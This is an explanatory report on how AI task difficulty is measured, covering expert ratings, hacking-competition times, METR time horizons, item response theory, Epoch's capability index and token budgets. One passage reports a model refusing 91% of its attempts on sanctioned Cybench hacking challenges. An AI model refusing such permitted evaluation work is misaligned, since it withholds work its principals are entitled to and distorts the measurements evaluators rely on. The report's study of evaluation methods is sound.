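FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, has four tiers, with research-level problems in the highest. Its difficulty ratings are more informative than a single level because mathematicians rate the required background separately from the work. They rate background from 1 (high school) to 5 (research level). For the work, they estimate how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas and how many more to carry out the solution.

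Rating thought and calculation separately matters when a model is much better at one than the other. Suppose two problems would each take an expert 10 hours. One needs 9 hours of thought and 1 of calculation, and the other needs 1 hour of thought and 9 of calculation. They have the same length, but the second would be far easier for a model that calculates quickly and rarely has original ideas. The hours can be added up and compared, but the background levels can only be ranked.

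A reviewer who attempts a mathematics problem before reading the solution has better evidence of how long the key idea takes to find than the problem's writer, who knew the idea from the start. If the evaluator records both people's ratings before they talk, the difference between the ratings also shows how closely raters agree.

Security competitions produce a measure of difficulty without any raters. In a capture-the-flag challenge, teams break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The first-solve time is how long the first successful team takes to find it. Cybench, a benchmark of 40 challenges from past competitions, measures difficulty by first-solve time, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

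A first-solve time is the time of the fastest team, so it depends on how many teams took part. Suppose a typical team needs 7 hours, all teams start at once, and their times have the same spread as METR's single timings. The fastest of 10 teams would then need about 2 hours, the fastest of 100 about 1 hour, and the fastest of 1,000 about 35 minutes. The same challenge would look nearly four times as hard with 10 teams as with 1,000. In real competitions, teams can also shorten the time by dividing the work among their members, or lengthen it by solving other challenges first. Evaluators therefore shouldn't mix first-solve times with the times of baseliners who work alone.

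Points have similar problems. Some organizers set the points in advance, which amounts to an expert rating. Others lower them as more teams succeed. Suppose a challenge starts at 500 points and loses points in proportion to the square of the number of successful teams, until it reaches a minimum of 100 at 50 teams. It would be worth 484 points after 10 teams solved it and 400 after 25. Its value would fall by 84 points between 10 and 25 teams but by 300 between 25 and 50, and a challenge that 50 teams solved would be worth the same as one that 200 solved. The share of teams that succeeded is a more useful measure of difficulty than the points.

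Skill tiers come closest to measuring a task's need for rare knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its cybersecurity tasks into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Tasks in the highest tier typically require about ten years of experience. For example, a specialist might need 20 minutes to find a flaw in an unusual industrial controller, while a good programmer might not find it in a month. If the specialist's time is used as the baseline, this is a 20-minute task, but it belongs in the expert tier.

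Knowledge that is rare among people is not necessarily hard for a model, which may have been trained on the controller's manual. An expert task could therefore be easier for AI than an apprentice task with many more steps. The tiers are also unevenly spaced, since ability doesn't grow at a fixed rate with years of experience. And they are too coarse to show some improvements. If a model goes from solving the easiest expert tasks to solving most of them, its highest tier doesn't change, so the evaluator needs to report success rates within each tier.

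To measure agreement between raters, an evaluator can have two specialists independently sort the same sample of tasks into tiers, then report how often they agree and how far apart they are when they don't. With four equally common tiers, random sorting would produce agreement on a quarter of tasks, so 60% agreement would be less impressive than it sounds. Disagreements by two tiers are worth discussing individually because they often mean that one specialist knows a shortcut.

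### METR's tasks of up to 200 hours

METR needed estimates more than before when it extended its scale in November 2026. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons had taken contractors 8 hours or less, as METR's February report points out. In March, Cotra guessed that the best models would reach a horizon of over 100 hours on the kind of software task METR uses by the end of the year, and thought that METR might struggle to create tasks that could measure it.

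The update by Kinniment and colleagues, published on 20 November, includes tasks of up to 200 hours, or five working weeks for one person. METR obtained formal baselines for only three of the easier-to-verify tasks, so the times for tasks this long are mainly estimates. The update also includes more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports, but the headline trend concerns the easier-to-verify ones.

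There are so few baselines because timing people is expensive. At the $100 an hour that METR has offered contractors, one attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $20,000 before any bonus. If one attempt in four succeeded and failures lasted as long as successes, each successful timing would take 800 hours and cost $80,000. People who can do such a task may also be unable to take five weeks off from their jobs.

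Kinniment and colleagues find that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months (95% confidence interval: 2.1 to 4.9 months). This is close to the four months that METR had earlier found for recent models, and shorter than the seven months it had found for the whole period since 2019. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, but the interval is wide enough to allow yearly growth anywhere from about 5.5-fold to more than fiftyfold.

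Three baselines are too few to correct the estimates well. If each of the three tasks has one successful timing, and METR's spreads for shorter tasks also apply to long ones, the difference between estimate and timing would have a spread of 1.31 for each task and 1.31/√3 = 0.76 for the average of the three. Using this average to correct all the other estimates could still easily introduce an error of a factor of 2.6 in either direction.

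If the error grows with length, it also changes the doubling time. Suppose the best horizon rises from 12 hours to 100 hours. This is 3.1 doublings, which take 11 months at 3.6 months each. If the estimates were right for the 12-hour tasks but the 100-hour tasks really took 50 hours, there would be only 2.1 doublings in those 11 months, and the doubling time would be 5.3 months, which is above the upper end of METR's interval.

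The estimates for the longest tasks could be too high or too low. Many of the highest estimates are likely to be too high, as in METR's earlier suite. But people who plan large projects often forget work that they discover only later, which would make the estimates too low. An evaluator who can't afford complete attempts could pay several people to work on each long task for 20 hours and then ask them for a new estimate. If the new estimates were higher on most tasks, the original ones were probably too low.

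Even an accurate length doesn't measure how precisely a task is specified. When Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra pointed out that agents had already written a browser and a C compiler, though not perfectly. These projects would take people weeks or months, but a compiler has to follow a detailed standard, and a programmer can test it on thousands of existing programs. Cotra thought that agents already had a horizon of over 100 hours on such extremely well-specified tasks. A 200-hour task with vaguer goals could be much harder, so evaluators should also record how complete the instructions are.

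### Long tasks that split into shorter ones

Cotra also doubts that the length of a very long task means the same thing as the length of a short one. A typical one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, is almost impossible to split between people because each step depends on the result of the last. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognizable parts, but they affect one another constantly, so the quickest way to write the game is probably for one person to do it in a day.

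A month of software work can be divided among people. One person can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds the inventory panel, both following a written design for how the parts fit together. Projects that take several person-years nearly always have such parts. Cotra compares them to an arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. A mathematician who thinks about one conjecture for a year may be doing a single year-long task, but Cotra considers this an exception.

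If all long projects were like the arithmetic test, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide the work and others would do the parts, using written records in place of a shared memory. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that no list of tasks captures. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more planning and documentation than a human team.

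For these reasons, a colleague of Cotra's at METR proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would then count as one hour, without a special rule defining a task. Cotra writes that team time and solo time had been very similar in METR's suite, whose tasks ranged from a second to perhaps 20 hours, but that they could soon diverge rapidly.

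The choice between solo time and team time would greatly affect the trend. Suppose the two are equal up to 20 hours, and above that team time grows with the square root of solo time. A task that takes one person 200 hours would then take a team 63 hours, and a 2,000-hour task would take a team 200 hours. If the horizon in team time kept doubling every four months, the horizon in solo time would double every two months once it passed 20 hours. This would look like a sudden acceleration even though the models had improved no faster than before. Cotra expects something like this if the proposal is right, and concludes that it is very hard to put an upper limit on software abilities by extending the solo trend.

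Measuring team time directly would cost even more than timing one person, and the result would depend on the size of the team and how well its members knew one another. A plan of the work gives a cheaper estimate. Suppose a 200-hour project begins with 20 hours of design, continues with four independent parts of 35 hours each, and ends with 40 hours of assembly. A team of four needs at least 20 + 35 + 40 = 95 hours, because the four parts can be done at the same time but the design and assembly can't. The experts who estimate solo time could draw up such a plan with little extra work, though they may underestimate the time people spend explaining things to each other.

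Team time also has a weakness, because a task that is easy to split can still be hard to complete. Suppose a project has ten independent 20-hour parts, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. Team time makes this a 20-hour task, so the agent's success rate should be 50%. But the agent will get all ten parts right at the first attempt only about once in a thousand tries. If it can tell which parts have failed, it can redo them and will need two attempts per part on average; otherwise, the project will almost certainly fail. Anyone estimating the length of a long task should therefore also record which parts can be checked before the whole task is finished.

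## Placing tasks by which models solve them

Experts can only guess how long a 200-hour task takes people, but an evaluator can run AI models on it and see which ones succeed. Relative placement requires only these results. The evaluator records which models solve which tasks, then fits an ability to each model and a difficulty to each task. Item response theory provides the formula for calculating a model's chance of solving a task from that ability and difficulty.

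### Three models and four tasks

Suppose models A, B and C attempt four tasks many times each, with these success rates:

| | Task W | Task X | Task Y | Task Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 50% | 25% | 4% |
| Model B | 90% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Model C | 99% | 96% | 90% | 50% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds, meaning successes divided by failures. A success rate of 75% gives odds of 3, 50% gives odds of 1, and 25% gives odds of one third. Apart from rounding, B's odds are three times A's on every task, and C's are nine times B's. Likewise, every model's odds on X are a third of its odds on W, its odds on Y are a third of those on X, and its odds on Z are a ninth of those on Y.

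Let each tripling of the odds count as one point, and let W have a difficulty of 0. The difficulties of X, Y and Z are then 1, 2 and 4. Model A has even odds on X, so its ability is also 1, and the abilities of B and C are 2 and 4. One rule now reproduces the whole table:

odds of success = 3^(ability − difficulty)

For model B on task Z, this gives 3^(2 − 4), or one ninth, which is a success rate of 10%.

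The zero and the size of a point were both free choices. Multiplying every number by 10 and adding 100 gives this scale:

| | A | B | C | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Second scale | 110 | 120 | 140 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 |

If the odds now triple every 10 points, the predictions are the same as before. Model B is 20 points below task Z, which is two triplings, so its odds are still one ninth. The added 100 disappears in the subtraction, and the new size of a point cancels the multiplication, so no further testing could show which scale is right. Model C has twice B's ability on the first scale but only 17% more on the second, so ratios of ability mean nothing. On both scales, though, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B.

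Not every model has to attempt every task. If A had attempted only W and X, and C only Y and Z, model B's results would still connect A and C. Comparing A and B on W and X would put B one point above A, and comparing B and C on Y and Z would put C two points above B. Without B, we couldn't tell how much harder Y and Z are than W and X.

Real results are noisier, so evaluators use a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that fit best. They often also give each task a slope, which sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Some tables don't fit this form. If A were better than B at programming but worse at reading maps, a single ability for each model couldn't describe both results. A task that no model has solved could have any difficulty above a certain level, so evaluators can't place it precisely until a stronger model solves it.

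### How Epoch joins benchmarks

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treat a whole benchmark as if it were one task:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4 has 1.60.

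The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same formula to data that Epoch keeps updating, and it covered 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty by construction, and the interval around any other score describes the model's position relative to them, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the extremes give little information about its capability.

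A one-point gain means different things on different benchmarks. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
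| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Near a score of 50%, one point raises the score by a quarter of the slope, or about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. Far above or below 50%, it adds almost nothing.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The two rises are equal only in the sense that both multiply the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor. A scale that compressed the top and used a differently shaped curve could fit the scores just as well, so the equal steps come partly from the choice of formula.

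### The index in late 2026

These are some of the scores in the data behind a trend that Epoch AI published in 2026:

| Model | Release | Score (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 (151–155) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159 (156–161) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 (159–166) |

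Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Among models without this training, it rose by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the interval for Fable 5 covers more than five months of progress. By early December 2026 the best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's model page *Claude Opus 4.5*, so the best model was further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 had been above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

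Epoch can make this comparison more cheaply than anyone could with a human-timed suite, because it pays nobody to attempt the tasks for the index and the original fit took a computer only a few seconds. Old benchmarks also connect recent models to ones that would score zero on any current benchmark. The formula predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues found that its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.81).

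But 173 has meaning only relative to the other scores. It doesn't show which jobs the best model could do, and it isn't tied to a particular kind of work. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where models have to work out where a picture was taken. Adding coding benchmarks would therefore raise Claude models relative to Google's, and adding picture benchmarks would lower them. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any new questions.

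A model's score can also change when the model has not. Claude Opus 4.5 had 149.97 points in the data behind the trend and 152 in early December. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 153, so the gap between them shrank from about three points to one. That two-point rise equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Epoch warns that new data can shift old scores slightly and that it may replace the two models that set the scale. Evaluators should date any score they quote and take all the scores in a trend from the same fit.

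Different versions of the index are even harder to compare. Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The reference page *Epoch AI* notes that few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a score on Anthropic's version doesn't correspond to the same score on Epoch's.

Ho and colleagues think their method also overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat. The first model to do well on such a benchmark is rated too highly, and its rating falls when other models catch up. Developers make this worse if they publish only a new model's most favorable results. Epoch tries to limit the effect by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but these results may arrive weeks after a release.

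### Predicting human time from latent difficulty

If difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time, a few timed tasks are enough to convert a whole latent difficulty scale into hours of human time. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tried this with individual tasks. It combined the 170 tasks in METR's first suite with four other benchmarks and estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each task. It then fitted a straight line to the METR tasks, relating latent difficulty to the logarithm of human time.

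The line has an R² of 0.81, and each unit of latent difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. Researchers can therefore estimate how long people would take on a task from another benchmark without having anyone attempt or read it. For example, a task three units harder than a 10-minute METR task would take people about 10 × 2.26³ minutes, or just under two hours.

A high R² is easier to reach on METR's suite because over a third of its tasks take people only seconds, while most of the others take minutes or hours. Any measure that separated these two groups would explain much of the variation. The error on a single task can still be large. If the natural logarithms of the task lengths have a standard deviation of 3, an R² of 0.81 leaves errors with a spread of 3 × √0.19, or 1.31. One prediction in five would then be wrong by more than a factor of 5. METR's researchers predict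 task lengths more accurately by reading the tasks, and their errors have a spread of 1.05.

Liu and colleagues checked their predictions on two benchmarks outside METR's suite. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rise with the annotators' time brackets and match them better than estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were bunched together. On Cybench, 92.3% of predictions are between half and twice the first-solve time, but R² is only 0.45. If both figures refer to logarithms of time, the tasks must have had similar first-solve times. Guessing the same typical time for every task would then have been right within a factor of two for about 80% of them. First-solve times also aren't comparable with METR's times, so close agreement would be partly luck.

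The Cybench check left out every task that no model had solved, because the latent difficulty of such tasks can't be estimated reliably. So an evaluator can't use the method on the tasks for which human times are hardest to get. Among tasks that models rarely solve, it may also rate faulty ones as hard. Its predictions for SWE-bench Verified extend to 64 hours, although annotators estimated that only three of the 500 issues would take over 4 hours. Some issues may be harder than they look. But if a faulty test rejects most correct fixes, models will rarely pass it, and the method will predict a long human time even if the repair takes ten minutes.

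Only six models in Liu and colleagues' data have results on both METR's suite and another benchmark, and the newest of the six dates from February 2025. If those six happened to be unusually good at fixing software issues relative to their general ability, every predicted time for SWE-bench Verified would be too short. The data also lack results for about half of the possible pairs of models and tasks. When Liu and colleagues deleted half of the results they had at random, the new difficulties still had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original ones, but the real gaps are not random.

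Such gaps may also affect how models rank. Liu and colleagues place Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, the reverse of their order in Epoch's index, and suspect that the choice of benchmarks is responsible. In their data, Opus 4.5 has results only on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which Claude models do better than their general capability predicts.

The method gives the best models of late 2025 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and a doubling time of about 6 months. That is close to METR's 7 months for the period since 2019, but the two horizons have different definitions. Liu and colleagues use the average human time of tasks at a given latent difficulty, while METR's success curve depends on the average difficulty of tasks at a given human time. Because difficulty and human time are imperfectly related, these averages lie on two different lines, whose slopes differ by a factor of R².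 Under METR's definition, one unit of latent difficulty corresponds to about 2.74 times as much human time instead of 2.26, so the same gains in ability would double the horizon in a little under 5 months.

A predicted time also can't be evidence that human time is a good unit. The method assigns long times to tasks that are hard for models, so its predicted human times always match AI difficulty. Finding where human time and AI difficulty differ requires timing people.

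### Converting index scores into horizons

Ho and colleagues made a similar conversion for whole models. They took the models for which METR had measured a horizon, chose about 60% of them at random, and fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, the result is

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

On the remaining 40% of the models, R² was 0.85. The formula gives 3 hours for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. METR measured about 2 hours 17 minutes.

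Single benchmarks usually did worse. The median R² was 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. For SWE-bench Verified, R² was negative, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. Combining benchmarks clearly helps, but newer models have both higher scores and longer horizons, so almost any measure of progress would correlate with METR's. A harder test would be to predict which of two models released in the same month has the longer horizon.

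Small errors in the index become large errors in the horizon because the formula is exponential. An extra 0.1 units of capability makes the horizon 45% longer. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, a gap that doubles the horizon in hours.

When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points appeared to match one doubling of METR's horizon. Later measurements don't fit this rule well. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155, 5 points more than GPT-5, so its horizon should be double GPT-5's, or about 4 hours 35 minutes. METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours. METR enlarged its suite between measuring GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, which may account for some of the difference. But the rule also makes a model's converted horizon change whenever its index score changes. Opus 4.5's score had risen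 two points by December, which would lengthen its converted horizon by 32% even with no new attempts at METR's tasks.

The rule is least reliable for the newest models, where evaluators would most like a substitute for slow human timings. The best score in December was 23 points above GPT-5's, which converts to a horizon of 55 hours at 5 points per doubling, 123 hours at 4 points, and 33 hours at 6. Until someone measures these models on tasks long enough to challenge them, evaluators can't tell which estimate is closest. A converted horizon is at best a forecast of what METR would find, and its interval should include the uncertainty in both the conversion and the index score.

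### Comparing models with people's success rates

A 50% horizon uses the same success rate as its threshold at every task length, but people's success rates differ across lengths. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes instead defining a model's horizon as the task length up to which it succeeds more often than METR's human baseliners.

The argument for this is that nobody knows whether people could meet the fixed standard. If the baseliners' success kept falling with length as it does on METR's tasks, they would complete only about 3% of tasks that take a month. It would then be odd to require an AI to complete 50% of them before calling it as good as a person. People do finish month-long projects, but those projects may consist of easier pieces than a month-long task on METR's trend.

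To find the new horizon, the essay fits one success curve to the baseliners and another to the model and looks for the point where they cross. With logarithms to base 2, the crossing point t is given by

log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

where h₁ and β₁ are the model's 50% horizon and slope, and h₂ and β₂ are the baseliners'. The baseliners' success rates of 50% at about 1.5 hours and 22% at 16 hours give a slope of 0.37. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours and a steeper slope of about 0.6. The curves cross at 4.5 hours, where both succeed on a little over a third of tasks. On shorter tasks GPT-5 does better, and on longer ones the baseliners do.

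Horizons defined in this way double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for 50% horizons over the same period. Much of this speed comes from the formula's denominator, which approaches zero as a model's slope approaches the baseliners', making the horizon very large. If GPT-5 kept its 50% horizon but had a slope of 0.5, the curves would cross at about 7.6 hours. At 0.4 they would cross at roughly 450 hours, and at 0.37 they would never cross.

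The essay accepts that horizons will become infinite and treats this as an advantage, since an AI could then be better than people at tasks of every length. It reports that a curve reaching infinity on a definite date fits the data much better than steady doubling, but says this result depends on the choice of early models.

Models have since come close to that point, and the measure has become unusable as a scale. METR's published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.41. Combined with the baseliners' curve from the first suite, this puts the crossing point at around 100,000 years. METR's corrected horizons, which allow for errors in task lengths, put it at about 300 hours. The correction shortened the 50% horizon by about a third but reduced the crossing point by a factor of millions.

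METR has played down the baseliners' success rates because its pay scheme encouraged people to quit. The essay answers that an imperfect comparison with people is still better than a percentage that has no connection to human performance. To allow for the objection, it repeats its forecast for hypothetical baseliners who succeed more often on 16-hour tasks. The same assumptions also change GPT-5's horizon, if the baseliners' success on one-minute tasks stays at about 92%:

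| Human success at 16 hours | Forecast date when AI is better at every length | GPT-5's horizon relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (from METR's data) | September 2026 | 4.5 hours |
| 50% | December 2026 | About 37 minutes |
| 80% | April 2027 | About 13 minutes |

GPT-5's horizon, which is what an evaluator would report, changes by a factor of 20. The forecast looks robust because it moves by only seven months.

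METR's objection is stronger than the table suggests, because the time limit was a problem as well as effort. METR limited paid time to 8 hours, so anyone who finished a 16-hour task had to work twice as fast as the typical successful person. A low success rate at that length partly reflects this limit. The agents had their own limits on time and tokens, and nobody set the two sets of limits to be equally strict.

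Better human data would make the comparison worthwhile. To collect it, an evaluator would have to pay people enough to keep trying, give them several times the expected length of the task, and record how many had succeeded after each hour. Even then, it would be safer to publish the two success rates side by side at each task length, such as 40% for a model and 60% for skilled people on 8-hour tasks, because those rates don't depend on where two fitted curves cross.

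## Counting tokens, steps, money and length of material

The scaffold records how many tokens and steps an agent uses on each task. Other measures, such as the fee for a freelance job or the running time of a video, come with the task itself. An evaluator can collect all of these even for tasks that no person has completed, but token counts also depend on the agent, and fees also depend on the client.

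### What tokens and steps count

At every step, the scaffold sends the model the instructions and the history so far, which count as input tokens, and the model returns its reasoning and next action, which count as output tokens. Because the scaffold resends the history each time, input tokens grow much faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the input totals about 240,000 tokens over 15 steps and 930,000 over 30. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge scientific ideas, reports that raising the limit from 15 messages to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally. Some scaffolds slow the growth by replacing older history with a summary.

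A token count therefore means little unless the evaluator says which tokens it includes. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, and found that the median call to a model sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. At that ratio, a limit of 115,000 output tokens would allow about as much work as a limit of 46 million total tokens.

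Steps are ambiguous too, because some scaffolds let a model batch several tool calls, such as clicks and commands, into one step. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OSWORLD 2.0*, ran two Claude models with and without batching on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim. These are the averages per task:

| Agent | Steps | Tool calls | Output tokens | Cost | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
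| Claude Opus 4.8, one call per step | 191 | 191 | 260,000 | $76 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 103 | 482 | 224,000 | $72 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call per step | 318 | 318 | 151,000 | $36 | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 161 | 597 | 150,000 | $34 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 95 | 150 | 37,000 | $26 | 13.0% |

With batching, each Claude model took about half as many steps but made roughly twice as many tool calls or more. The same tasks, done by the same models, therefore looked easier when measured in steps and harder when measured in tool calls.

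### Why counts differ between agents

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified four times with the same scaffold. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per issue than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 issues that all of them solved, so the gap isn't just a result of weaker models getting stuck. Cost also varied by chance. A model's most expensive run on an issue typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases runs on the same issue differed by a factor of 30.

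The scaffold can have an even larger effect. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes joint tests by government institutes that evaluate AI. On a set of hacking exercises called Intercode, the testers removed the agents' tool for running Python programs, though the agents could still run Python from the command line. Token use rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for another.

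If agents differed only in how wasteful they were, an evaluator could correct for it by dividing each agent's counts by its average. But agents also work in different ways. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct requests to software, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those methods and clicking through the screen. Suppose one agent writes scripts and another clicks, and both complete these two tasks:

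| | Scripting agent | Clicking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rename 100 invoices by date | 8 steps | 120 steps |
| Line up the pictures on a slide | 60 steps | 30 steps |

The scripting agent renames all the invoices with one short program, but it has to edit the slide's file and check the result repeatedly. The clicking agent drags the pictures into place but has to open every invoice. By step count, the slide is harder for the scripting agent and the invoices are harder for the clicking agent. If we average the step counts, the ranking depends on the mix of agents. With one of each, the averages are 64 steps for the invoices and 45 for the slide. With three scripting agents and one clicking agent, they are 36 and 52.5, which makes the slide the harder task.

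### How failed runs distort the counts

An agent that can't solve a task often keeps trying until it reaches a limit. In the joint exercise, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones averaged 28. *ProjDevBench* (2026), which has agents build whole software projects, found a rank correlation of −0.73 between tokens used and score. Harder projects may need more work, but failing agents may also carry on for longer. A task with a faulty test can use up the whole budget, so doubling the limit would double the task's apparent difficulty.

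Agents also differ in when they stop. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, one model in the joint exercise reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of failed tasks, while the other reached it on only 19% because it often gave up early. Some failures, such as refusals, use so few steps that the task looks easy. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 91% of its Cybench attempts, averaged 1.4 tool calls per attempt, compared with 20.6 for GPT-5.5.

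Counting only successful runs avoids these problems but leaves unsolved tasks without a count. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve each task, which removes much of the waste. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares this minimum with human time on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The minimum rises roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes people ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary widely around this trend. The minimum also tends to fall as more agents attempt a task, just as the first-solve time in a hacking competition falls as more teams compete.

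Bai and colleagues found a much weaker link between average token use and the annotators' time brackets on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.32. About 7% of the issues rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour. The two results are compatible because METR's tasks cover a much wider range of lengths. Token counts can distinguish a five-minute task from a ten-hour one, but variation between agents and runs can easily hide the difference between 20 minutes and 40.

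### Token budgets

A token budget is a condition of the test, not a measure of the task, and changing it can greatly change the score. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model limited to 115,000 output tokens passed only 1 of 48 runs in which it had to construct a simulation. The researchers then doubled the limit on two of the tasks but left the old limit in the instructions. Successes on those tasks rose from 1 of 8 to 4 of 4.

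McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of budgets more broadly. On five benchmarks, they gave six models from 2025 and 2026 more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The budgets grew by different amounts, so the last column below divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in score (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
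|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

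The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its usual budget is already close to the largest in the study. The figure for FrontierMath is uncertain because it comes from just 12 problems. Some of the gains come from repeated guessing. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and on every benchmark except HealthBench, a run counted as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when agents learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they didn't. Evaluators who accept only one answer should expect smaller gains.

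Token budgets especially affect time horizons, because long tasks need the most tokens and agents run out on them first. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14, and made the fitted trend for models of the past year about 60% steeper. The 14 hours are an extrapolation, since AISI says the longest task in this suite takes 12 hours. Directly measured success rates also rose with the budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by a roughly constant number of percentage points.

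More tokens don't always help. One model in the joint exercise had often reached its token limit on Cybench, but doubling the limit to 5 million hardly changed its success rate. In 55% of its runs, it had repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Kassianik and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger budget can depend on the kind of work. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% of Cybench challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86% with $2.10. On questions about tracing past break-ins, doubling its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

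Even where more tokens help, one long run may be no better than several short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares solutions on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Making ten times as many independent attempts and picking the best gains exactly 400 points, because the best solution overall is ten times as likely to come from the larger set. Agents kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets they gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

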